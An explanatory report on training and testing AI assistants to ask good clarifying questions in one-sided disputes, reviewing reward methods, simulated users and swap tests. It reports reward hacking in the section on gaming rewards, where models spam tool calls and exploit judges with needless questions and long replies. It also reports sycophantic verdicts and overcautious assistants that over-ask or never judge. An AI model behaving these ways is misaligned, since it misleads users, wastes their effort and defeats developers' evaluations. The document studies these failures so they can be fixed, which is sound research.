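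*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the approach to longer conversations by scoring a reply on the simulated turns that come after it.

### Removing facts from software issues

Factual questions with two meanings are very different from disputes with a missing fact. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) came closer to such disputes by deleting facts from software issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. They first measured which facts mattered. When they hid one to three kinds of information from an issue, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other details of the failure seemed to help most, followed by guidance on how to make the fix, though the estimates were too imprecise to be sure of the order.

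The researchers also argue that the facts people most often omit are not the most useful ones. This claim is uncertain, because their table lists one kind of information as missing from 65% of the vague issues and their text lists another.

They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to make training examples from real issues in four steps:

1. Remove some of the facts from the issue.
2. Compare the result with the original and list what is missing.
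3. Turn the gaps into questions.
4. Discard questions that mention anything found only in the original.

The last step also matters for disputes, because a question writer who has read the full £4,000 record might write "What did you agree in March?" A model trained on that question would learn to ask questions that assume facts it could not know.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 3,000 of these examples. The model still often asked about details already in the issue, and it reused generic questions instead of adapting them to the case. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with another 1,000 issues, rewarding questions that were new, specific, answerable and likely to matter. The table shows how often the coding agent succeeded on 250 test issues when each model asked the questions.

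| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B after fine-tuning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full issue supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

Training a small model to copy good questions barely helped. Reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the improvement and brought the model level with GPT-5, with a lead of only three issues. It asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, so questions that users cannot answer may be almost worthless. The trained model also seemed to avoid asking questions when it had nothing useful to ask. For example, it asked no questions on one issue where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones.

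Even so, the full issue contained answers to only about 37% of the trained model's questions. The model had one chance to ask, and the simulated user answered from the original text. Someone who reports a bug normally wants it fixed and has no reason to hide the error message.

### Anthropic's relationship scenarios

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations much more like the £4,000 one. Researchers sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. A classifier found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 76% were about health, careers, relationships or money.

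An automatic grader then checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic focused on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. One common pattern was that Claude agreed the other person was in the wrong when it had only the user's account. Anthropic considers it a fault to give confident verdicts on such accounts, such as agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user.

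Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in an average of 15% on other topics. Anthropic suggests that pushback, together with hearing only one side, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. But if pushback had the same effect on every topic, the extra pushback would explain only about half a percentage point of the 16-point gap between the sycophancy rate for relationships and the overall rate, so hearing one side may matter more.

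Anthropic wrote synthetic relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's constitution.

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new model received part of the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder to change course. In this stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic warns that many things change between models, so without a comparison it cannot say how much the new training data contributed.

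The scenarios are probably better at training a model to hold its position than at training it to find out what happened. As Anthropic describes it, the grader compares Claude's behaviour with the constitution and has no full record of the facts for checking the verdict. A firm reply that the partner had every right to the £4,000 could pass as frank, even if the partner had no right to it.

### A data set for disputes

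Court cases are a good source of fuller records, because the court has usually heard both sides. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 461 Chinese and American court opinions. Legal experts wrote each important fact twice, once as the client believed it and once as the court record had it. About 69% of the 5,532 pairs were in dispute. A simulated client talks to the assistant using the client's version, and graders compare the assistant's work with both versions. The experts also checked that an assistant could work out each disputed point from undisputed facts.

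In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote two consultations for each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one complete and one without facts crucial to the dispute. Both versions have the same number of turns, so a model can't tell them apart by conversation length. Both data sets present only one party's side to the assistant. They were built for testing, but developers could make training cases in much the same way.

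Each case in a data set of everyday disputes should start with a full record that includes a timeline, any documents, what each party knew, and a verdict from people who have read the rest. If the record comes from a court, it should separate claims the court found false from claims a party merely failed to prove.

Each party then tells their own version. The user's is the £4,000 message. The partner might write, "I took back £4,000 I'd lent our business, as we'd agreed, and now I'm being called a thief. Did I do anything wrong?" This leaves out that the agreement depended on there being enough cash, and that rent is due on Friday. Each version is true but incomplete, and an assistant that asks good questions should reach much the same verdict from either.

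People could write these versions more realistically than a program that deletes sentences. In a small study for LexPilot, 16 students read about a case for two minutes, then described it from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the key details and the other students 68.1%, though their messages were of similar length. A developer could also assign sides, as Stillwell and Baumeister did, and have some people write as the user and others as the partner.

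The data set also needs variations on each dispute, so that the model learns when a question is worth asking.

| Full record | What the user writes | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| In March, the partners agreed that a £4,000 loan could be repaid | The usual message, with no mention of March | Ask about earlier dealings, then say it is probably not theft |
| In March, they agreed only to change banks, and the partner had no claim to the money | The same message, with no mention of March | Ask the same question, then say it may well be theft |
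| The loan agreement again | "Should I ask my partner what the £4,000 was for?", with no mention of March | Say yes without asking anything |
| The loan agreement again | The whole story, including the loan and the condition about cash | Give a verdict without asking anything |

The hidden change of banks doesn't affect the verdict, but the assistant can't know that in advance. It gets the same message as in the loan case, so the same first reply has to be right for both. Developers should score that reply across all the records that fit the message, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did for users who wanted different answers. Scoring each record separately would reward lucky guesses. The bank case also stops the model from learning that a hidden fact always clears the absent person.

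The request for advice about speaking to the partner teaches the model that a missing fact may not matter to the question, and the complete story teaches it to stop asking when nothing is missing. Models need this practice. Prompted to ask when necessary, Claude Opus 5 recognised 84% of LexPilot's incomplete consultations but only 61% of the complete ones. It treated the other 39% of the complete ones as incomplete.

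Poor questions also made Claude Opus 5's predictions worse. When it predicted the outcome of the incomplete cases without asking anything, it scored 0.431 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the court and 0 means no better than chance. It scored 0.557 after questions that recovered the missing facts and 0.386 after questions that missed them.

The complete and incomplete messages should be similar in length and tone. Otherwise, the model could learn to question anyone who writes briefly or sounds angry.

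### Simulated users who forget, shade or withhold

A data set like this needs simulated users who don't reveal the hidden fact at the first opportunity, and few exist. *ChatChecker* (2025) points out that existing simulators mostly play cooperative users. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), they are over-agreeable because the language models behind them are. Using a better model may not help, since *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that more capable models were not necessarily more realistic.

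*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that searches for personas that behave like real users by varying their tone, pace and how much they disclose. In blind tests, people judged the resulting simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as standard ones. Training with them raised an assistant's success with real people by 23%. But the personas change only how users communicate, and even a terse or impatient customer wants the assistant to have the facts it needs.

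DLawBench, one of the legal data sets, includes clients who are cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. Assistants did worse with dependent clients, who are unsure what matters, and withdrawn ones, who volunteer little. They had much less trouble with adversarial clients, who challenge the assistant, perhaps because a client who argues reveals more than one who says little.

LexPilot tested one simulated user who answers the first relevant question vaguely and another whose first answer is incomplete or mistaken. Claude Opus 5's agreement with the court fell from 0.518 with a standard user to 0.478 with the vague user and 0.450 with the mistaken one. Both users are still easy to deal with, and neither has a reason to hide the truth. The vague user answers fully if asked again, and the mistaken one corrects the error in the next turn without being asked.

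For disputes, developers could write rules for three kinds of uncooperative user. All three know about the March agreement when the assistant asks about earlier dealings.

| User | Typical reply | What brings out the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets | "Nothing I can think of." | A reminder, such as a question about times when the business was short of cash |
| Shades | "They put some money in once, but we both have." | Asking how much it was and what they said about it afterwards |
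| Withholds | "We never signed anything." | Possibly a question about spoken agreements, possibly nothing |

Some of the simulated users who withhold facts should never reveal the agreement, and a few should lie about it, so that the assistant must learn to stop asking and give a conditional verdict. If every simulated user gave in eventually, the model would learn that repeated questions always work, and it would wear out real users who had nothing more to tell it.

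Developers also need to check that the simulated users follow their rules. LexPilot tested its standard user in 72 cases. The user answered 94.4% of direct questions correctly and fully, and gave away hidden facts in 5.6% of cases when a question only mentioned the legal topic. An uncooperative user needs the same check, because the model playing it may start being helpful or invent facts.

Most of the simulated users should be honest and have nothing important to add, because a model trained only with users who hide something could learn to suspect everyone. None of these studies measured how many real users forget, distort or withhold facts, so developers would have to guess the proportions at first and adjust them after trials with real people.

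## Rewards for asking well and stopping in time

A developer who has good cases and realistic simulated users still has to decide how to score each of the model's attempts. The model has to learn when to ask, so that it questions a user who sends the £4,000 message but simply answers one who tells the whole story. It also has to learn what to ask, because some facts, such as the name of the bank, wouldn't help it reach a verdict.

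Scoring only the final verdict is a poor way to teach an assistant to ask well and stop in time. Suppose the assistant asks about earlier dealings, learns of the March agreement, then gets the law wrong and calls the withdrawal theft. It scores zero, so training discourages the good question along with the bad verdict. If it instead asks a pointless question about the bank and then guesses the right verdict, it gets full marks, and training encourages the pointless question.

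Several methods for teaching models to ask questions build on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model attempts each case several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that case. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, early in training, such ties made up 31% to 42% of groups on two sets of interactive tasks and 76% to 81% on a third, where conversations could last 50 turns.

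It is also hard to reward questions in training when a model rarely asks them. Qwen3.5-27B asks a question 1.6% of the time when a query has a hidden goal. At that rate, five attempts at the same query would include a question only about 8% of the time.

### DialogGRPO, step by step

Zhang and colleagues, who built VagueBench, designed DialogGRPO to score each question separately. They prepare the scores in advance, using the 4,680 complete queries not set aside for testing.

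For each query, the method first builds a graph of the states a conversation can reach. A state is the set of facts the assistant has so far, starting with those left in the vague version of the query. At each state, a large language model, GLM-5.1, proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers each one. A question that brings out a new fact leads to a new state. Any other question adds no state but stays in the graph as an example of a poor question. A branch ends when the assistant has every fact, when another model judges that the assistant has enough for a good answer, or when the branch reaches a fixed depth.

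An assistant can learn the same facts through different conversations, for example by learning the budget before or after the location. DialogGRPO merges the states these conversations lead to and keeps the shortest conversation.

Each question's score has two parts. *Immediate information gain* is a fixed amount for every new fact the question brings out, up to a cap. *Lookahead value* estimates how well the conversation will go from there. To calculate it, the program follows several random paths from the new state to an end, scores each path, and takes the average. The score for a path is:

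answer coverage − λ × number of further questions

The length penalty λ makes a short conversation score better than a long one that gathers the same facts. A question that reveals nothing gets the average lookahead value at its state, minus λ for the wasted turn.

The program then compares the candidate questions at each state. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the question's *advantage*. Finally, the model trains on the candidates by maximising the average of:

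exp(advantage / β) × log P(question)

P is the probability that the model would ask that question at that point. The exponential weight makes the model imitate better questions more strongly, and a smaller β increases this effect. The simulated user doesn't have to run during this stage, because its replies are already in the graph.

Suppose the £4,000 message leaves out three facts: the loan, the March agreement and Friday's rent. For illustration, each new fact earns 0.10, λ is 0.05 and β is 1. A question about past dealings reveals the loan, and two more questions always reveal the rest, so its lookahead value is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90. A question about bills reveals the rent. Half the paths that follow also score 0.90, but the other half never reveal the March agreement and score 0.50, so the average is 0.70. The question about the bank gets the average of 0.90 and 0.70, minus 0.05, which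 is 0.75.

| Candidate question | Immediate gain | Lookahead value | Score | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What money has either of you lent the business or taken out?" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| "What bills are due this week?" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.46 | 0.63 |
| "Which bank is the account with?" | 0 | 0.75, after the penalty | 0.75 | −0.93 | 0.40 |

The first two questions each reveal one fact, so they differ only in their lookahead value. The model imitates the question about past dealings roughly ten times as strongly as the one about the bank.

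### What DialogGRPO achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B this way and compared it with three other versions of the same model. The table shows how often each version asked a question.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Goal hidden | Most information hidden | Complete query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the highest-scoring conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
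| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Most of DialogGRPO's advantage over the prompt came from the example conversations, since ordinary fine-tuning on the best of them did nearly as well.

The model's restraint on complete queries probably comes mostly from examples in which the assistant stops and answers, since the fine-tuned version asked questions on only three more of the 250 complete queries than DialogGRPO did. The researchers instead credit the comparison between candidates, which they argue suppresses asking when every candidate would gain little. The training formula doesn't obviously do this. If all the candidates score the same, each has an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, so the model would imitate all of them equally.

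Answer coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on queries with a hidden goal, and from 0.38 to 0.67 when most of the information was hidden. It also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete queries, where the model rarely asked anything, so part of the gain on vague queries may come from fuller answers instead of better questions.

Removing either part of the score made the model worse. Without lookahead value, coverage fell by 0.06 to 0.07, while the number of items recovered per turn hardly changed. Without immediate gain, the number of items recovered per turn fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on queries with a hidden goal, but by only 0.02 on queries where most of the information was hidden.

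The skill transferred less well to other tasks. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%. A Gemma model of the same size, trained the same way, reached 34.4%. On MultiWOZ, which includes tasks such as booking hotels and trains, Qwen's success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7% and Gemma's from 15.1% to 17.8%, while GPT-5.4 reached 39.9% without the training. A smaller Llama model learned when to ask better than it learned what to ask. It asked for clarification on 77% to 82% of VagueBench's vague queries, but recovered only about half as much per turn as Qwen.

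### Scoring a question by what the reply changes

DialogGRPO needs a list of the hidden facts. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, need only the right answer and a label that says whether the original question was ambiguous. Their method, CIGAsk, measures how far the user's reply moves a language model towards the right answer. They call this *counterfactual information gain*:

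gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Suppose the right verdict on the £4,000 is "probably not theft". If the user's reply about March raises the model's probability for that verdict from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.42.

A frozen copy of the model supplies these probabilities. When the researchers used the model being trained instead, the measure changed as the model changed, and the final model asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% with the frozen copy.

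The information gain affects what the model asks. A second reward affects when it asks:

| | Model asks | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward for asking for clarification is 0.6 higher than for answering when the question is ambiguous, and 0.3 lower when it is clear. The model therefore loses more reward by failing to ask a necessary question than by asking an unnecessary one. The model also gets a score for the accuracy of its final answer.

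The researchers trained separate models on three existing data sets of questions, some of them ambiguous, and used GPT-4o to simulate the user. Their main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts. One question requests a tax figure without giving the year, and the table lists both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", got the same question back and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

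On PACIFIC, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.795 for accuracy, compared with 0.581 after ordinary fine-tuning. It asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. Gemma-2-9B, trained with the same method, asked for clarification on about 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones, so the starting model seems to matter a great deal for over-asking.

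Without the second reward, the model asked questions in only 17% of ambiguous cases. Without the information gain reward, it still asked in 76% of them, but its answers after a question were less accurate (0.700 instead of 0.768). The two rewards work roughly as Li and colleagues intended, although each result comes from a single training run.

CIGAsk is harder to apply to personal disputes than to tax figures, because a verdict on a business partner often has no single right answer. Someone would also have to label which accounts of a dispute warrant a question.

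### Asking, answering conditionally or abstaining

The rewards in CIGAsk treat a reply as either a question or an answer, but a conditional verdict is neither. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score it separately in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. Their method, ACA-RL, uses a language model to sort each reply into one of five kinds.

| Reply when a necessary fact is missing | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the fact | 1.0 |
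| Gives an answer that depends on the fact | 0.6 |
| Declines to give a definite answer | 0.3 |
| Gives a definite answer on a stated assumption | −0.3 |
| Gives a definite answer and invents the fact | −1.0 |

The training data contains 120,000 maths and logic problems from which a program has removed or altered something essential. In one original problem, a contest awards 5 points for each right answer and takes off 2 for each wrong one. A student answers ten questions and scores 29 points, and the task is to find how many answers were right. The altered version states that right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, without giving the amounts. Models often invent the missing numbers and solve the problem.

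The researchers tested the method on 274 other altered problems, scoring the same five kinds of reply from 0 to 100. A model that declined every time would still score 50. With the method, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7, compared with 8.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning on complete problems and 48.7 after training to say "I don't know". The larger Qwen3-14B scored 57.2, compared with 49.4 after the "I don't know" training.

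Learning to notice missing facts also made the models slightly worse at ordinary problems. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% on a set of school maths problems after training with ACA-RL, compared with 93.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In a smaller experiment, raising the share of incomplete problems from 30% to 50% lowered that score from 90.1% to 82.1%.

In ACA-RL, the user never replies, so the model gets full marks for asking even if its question would not have helped. The model is also penalised for stating assumptions, although OpenAI recommends doing so for many ordinary requests. The penalty makes sense for a maths problem, where any invented number is arbitrary, but an assistant can reasonably assume that someone who asks for a restaurant wants one that is open.

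### Scoring the wording or the conversation

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model directly for the question it asks. The model earns one point for putting its reasoning and question in the right format, and another if a language model judges the question relevant, clear, specific and useful. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the roughly 25,000 training conversations, in which a user asks for help with a task such as booking a hotel but leaves something ambiguous.

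Qwen2.5-7B then completed 46.2% of test tasks, up from 25.6%, and its conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Training the model to prefer successful conversations with questions over failed ones without them worked almost as well, at 45.7%, so the judge's detailed criteria may have added little. Claude Sonnet 4 both played the user and was the main judge, so Qwen may have learned to ask the kind of question Claude prefers.

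*CollabLLM* scores a reply on the simulated turns that follow it. The reward adds a task-success score to a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts up to 1 point for the amount of text. This penalty reflects the user's effort better than a count of turns, because a long question takes more effort than a short one.

CollabLLM is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on simulated conversations about documents, code and maths. Its accuracy on the maths problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, those who used CollabLLM finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model, but some participants said it asked for information they had already given.

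After training on code alone, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in a different test, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. But Zhang and colleagues report that on VagueBench it asked for clarification on fewer than 5% of the vague queries. Learning to collaborate on documents or code doesn't seem to teach a model to notice missing information in general.

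### How models can game these rewards

Reinforcement learning can teach a model any behaviour that raises its score, including behaviour the developer never wanted. This is usually called *reward hacking*, and its simplest form with clarifying questions is asking too many.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) gives an example from a related task, answering chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version of the reward counted how many of the necessary calls the model made and ignored extra ones. The model learned to make 18.3 calls per question when about three would have been enough. Half of the calls were repeats, and in 97% of cases the model used up its allowance without giving an answer. Adding precision to the reward, so that unnecessary calls lowered the score, solved the problem. A reward for facts recovered could similarly teach an assistant to ask people too many questions unless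 it also includes a penalty such as DialogGRPO's λ.

SpeakRL has no such penalty. Its judge gives 0 to any reply without a question, even when the user has already supplied all the necessary information. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage long or repetitive questions in other settings. CIGAsk penalises questions about clear cases, but in an ambiguous case the model gets its 0.3 for asking any question. A useless question in such a case therefore scores better than answering immediately, even though it earns no information gain.

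Language models that act as judges are also easy to exploit. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to imitate human conversation, with a small language model as judge. The models learned to get high marks by asking needless clarifying questions, writing very long replies and repeating themselves. Adding a reward based on length led to other tricks. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge helps, but using one throughout training was too expensive.

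A model can also ask for many facts in one question. DialogGRPO's immediate gain increases with the number of new facts, and its length penalty counts turns. If one question matches several hidden facts, VagueBench's simulated user reveals all of them. "What are your budget, location, occasion and seating preferences?" would therefore score well, although a real person might answer only the first part. The cap on immediate gain reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Compound questions do more harm in a dispute, because it could be unclear which part a single "no" answers.

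A model can also seek a high reward by asking very general questions. Kong and colleagues reward a question when the reply changes what the model does next, so "Tell me everything" might score well because it prompts a long reply. Of the 10% of turns with the highest rewards, 59% were targeted questions and 12% were general ones. Their method reduces the weight of this reward once attempts at the same task start to produce different results. Without that adjustment, general questions became much more common.

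Other questions work only because the simulated user is so cooperative. VagueBench's user reveals a fact whenever a question matches its topic, even if the wording is tactless or leading. "Did you agree to this?" would bring out the March agreement just as reliably as a careful question about past dealings, so training with that user wouldn't reward a model more for asking the careful one. GLM-5.1 is also given the hidden facts when it proposes questions for DialogGRPO, so it might write questions that assume an agreement the assistant couldn't know about. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' filter for software questions, which discards any that mention a hidden fact, would help here too.

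Kong and colleagues tested their trained model with a stronger simulated user and with one that had stricter instructions. Average scores stayed the same or rose. This suggests the model hadn't just learned the habits of one simulator, but neither replacement was given a motive to mislead the model.

### Rewards for self-serving users

These rewards mostly assume that a well-aimed question gets a true answer. If the answer is false, the reward can penalize a good question. Li and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used a small, unreliable language model as the simulated user. Its reply matched the user's real meaning in only one of the eight conversations they checked by hand. The model trained with it asked for clarification about 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%, and its answers after asking were much less accurate.

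A user who denies the March agreement would have the same effect. Suppose again that the right verdict is "probably not theft" and the frozen model gives it a 20% chance. CIGAsk's formula rewards a good question with 0.42 if the user admits the agreement, as before, but penalizes the same question by 0.15 if the user denies it and the chance falls to 5%.

None of these methods deals with this problem. The changes below are proposals, and they would need testing.

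The first is to score a question by its average result over many simulated users, including some who forget, distort or withhold facts. Suppose half the users with an agreement would admit it when asked an open question about past dealings, but only a fifth would when asked "Did you agree to this?" With the figures above, the open question would average about 0.13 and the blunt one about −0.04, so the scores would reward careful wording. The average should also cover users who truthfully say there was no agreement.

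The second is to score the final verdict against the full record of the dispute. VagueBench's answer coverage measures how well an answer fits what the user wanted, which works for restaurant recommendations. But in a dispute, a user who wants to hear that their partner is a thief would give that verdict high marks even if it was wrong. The reward should also give no credit just for getting the user to admit something. Some simulated users should be honest but suggestible, so that they agree to "I'm sure you two had some arrangement" when there was none. A leading question like that would then score lower because it led to the wrong verdict.

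Third, the best reply should depend on the conversation so far. ACA-RL always ranks asking highest, so in a longer conversation it could teach a model to keep pressing someone who has refused to answer. A better reward would rank a question highest at the start, and a conditional verdict highest after a refusal or a clearly evasive reply. The earlier scoring for the £4,000 case already favours stopping when the user won't answer, because a conditional verdict earns 2 points and each question subtracts 1. If the user will never mention March, one question followed by a conditional verdict scores 1, and four questions followed by the same verdict score −2.

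However, training on those scores would need the higher penalty for a false accusation. Under the original penalty, if the user admits nothing when asked, blaming the partner scores slightly better than a conditional verdict, so a model could learn to ask once and then blame the partner.

Fourth, the penalty should count separate requests for information, so that four questions in one message bring the same penalty as four asked one by one. It could also be higher for intrusive questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that developers could use methods like theirs to make assistants collect personal information they don't need, and recommend giving users a clear way to decline. For that option to work in training, the reward must not fall just because a user declines. Some simulated users should also leave when the assistant sounds accusing, ending the conversation with a low score.

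Even with these changes, developers would not know how real people respond. If a simulated user admits the agreement half the time after an open question, it does so because somebody wrote that rule, and the model will learn the wording that works best under that rule. Developers could first give people the facts of a dispute and a reason to win it, record how they answer differently worded questions, and then base the simulated users on the results.

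## Testing whether an assistant investigates well

A model can earn high rewards in training by learning the habits of its simulated users, so developers also need to test it on disputes it has not seen. As in training, each dispute should have a complete version, which the assistant should judge straight away, and an incomplete version, in which only the simulated user knows a material fact. The £4,000 message counts as incomplete even if the partners never made an agreement.

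The test then measures four things in order:

1. **Whether the assistant asks.** Developers should report the ask rate separately for complete and incomplete cases.
2. **Whether the question reaches the material fact.** A question about which bank holds the account does not.
3. **Whether the verdict changes as it should.** News of the March agreement should move the assistant away from theft. News that the partners only agreed to change banks should not.
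4. **What the exchange cost the user.** This includes the time it took, the words they had to type and any private details they had to reveal.

Suppose an assistant is given 100 cases that are each missing a fact. It asks questions in 80 of them, learns the missing fact in 48, and reaches the right verdict in 36 of those. It therefore fails to ask in 20 cases, asks the wrong thing in 32, and misjudges the facts in 12. This assistant would improve more by asking better questions than by asking more often.

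A correct verdict alone does not show that an assistant investigated well, because it may have guessed. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model answered 60 to 70% of cases correctly in MediQ, a medical test of question-asking, using only the incomplete information it started with. The paper's own test uses groups of problems that start with the same information but have different answers, so a guess that is right for one problem is wrong for the others. The test also records whether the model collected enough facts to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave.

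Someone should check that each removed fact matters. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), eight people reviewed 504 generated conversations and found that some facts listed as necessary only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway. The researchers corrected the lists and dropped 81 conversations.

### When few conversations are incomplete

Suppose an assistant asks a question in 80% of incomplete conversations and 20% of complete ones. Its questions will seem more useful if a larger share of its conversations are incomplete.

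| Incomplete conversations per 1,000 | Warranted questions | Unnecessary questions | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 300 | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |

This assistant would look sensible on a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete cases. But if only 50 in 1,000 real conversations were incomplete, it would seem obstructive, because more than four in five of its questions would be unnecessary. For half of its questions to be warranted, it would have to cut its ask rate on complete cases from 20% to about 4%. Even the model trained with DialogGRPO would ask slightly more unnecessary questions than warranted ones in those conversations, if it kept its ask rates from VagueBench's harsher and complete queries.

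Developers should therefore use real conversations to estimate how many are incomplete, separately for each kind of request. The share is probably much higher for disputes than for restaurant requests. When the stakes are high, as with serious accusations, it may be acceptable if only a small share of the assistant's questions are warranted. With the earlier scores for the £4,000 case, a question was worth asking even when the chance of an innocent explanation was only 3%.

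### The swap test

In a *swap test*, developers present the same dispute to the assistant from each party's side, in separate conversations, and compare its verdicts. One conversation starts with the £4,000 message and the other with the partner's version, in which they took back a loan as agreed. If the assistant tells the user this is theft and tells the partner they did nothing wrong, at least one verdict must be mistaken, even if developers don't know which.

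*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a swap test on 11 models with 1,591 conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged each poster not at fault, and GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other person's point of view. The models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", using the forum's codes. On average, they judged both people not at fault in 48% of the pairs of original and rewritten posts. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-5 at 22%.

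Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on four newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They tested each model both through its API, which developers use to build the model into their own software, and through its public website.

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
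| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The API results are mixed compared with those of older models from the same companies in ELEPHANT. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides half as often as GPT-4o, which did so in 40% of pairs, but about as often as GPT-5. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Sonnet 3.7. The newer Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models cleared both sides about twice as often on the companies' websites as through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that the companies' instructions to be warm and supportive may explain this, but their study can't show which feature of the websites was responsible. Developers should test the product people use and test it again after updates, since OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model while Klem and Peters were collecting data.

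Some of the inconsistency may come from the stories themselves. A model that clears both sides may sometimes be judging two different sets of facts fairly. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she had "a much-needed night" out with coworkers. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, checked the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points.

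Real parties leave out details too, and a model that can reply only with a code can't ask about them. To test how well an assistant investigates, developers should let it question each party before it decides. Its first impressions may differ between the parties, but its final verdicts should agree. It should tell the user that the withdrawal probably wasn't theft and tell the partner that they should have given notice. If neither party will discuss March, it should give both of them verdicts conditional on the same facts.

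Developers can also compare the assistant's reply to the user with its judgement of a neutral account of the same dispute. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that seven models were more agreeable or non-committal when they replied to the user than when they judged the same behaviour independently. In every model, verdicts changed from "at fault" to "not at fault" more often than the reverse.

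Verdicts also vary by chance. Klem and Peters submitted every pair to the websites three times, and the result varied for about 9% of the pairs. Developers should therefore run each version several times before attributing a different verdict to who was speaking. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sampled each model's answer to a moral question 21 times before testing whether pressure changed it.

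### Catching a model that never judges

An assistant that always replies "I can't judge this without hearing both sides" never contradicts itself, so it passes a swap test that looks only for conflicting verdicts. It would also get a perfect score on ELEPHANT, which counts only the pairs where a model clears both sides. Cheng and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3-8B to be less sycophantic, and in two of them the rate of clearing both sides fell from 68% to zero. But they flagged these results because both versions had failed to give a verdict on most of the posts.

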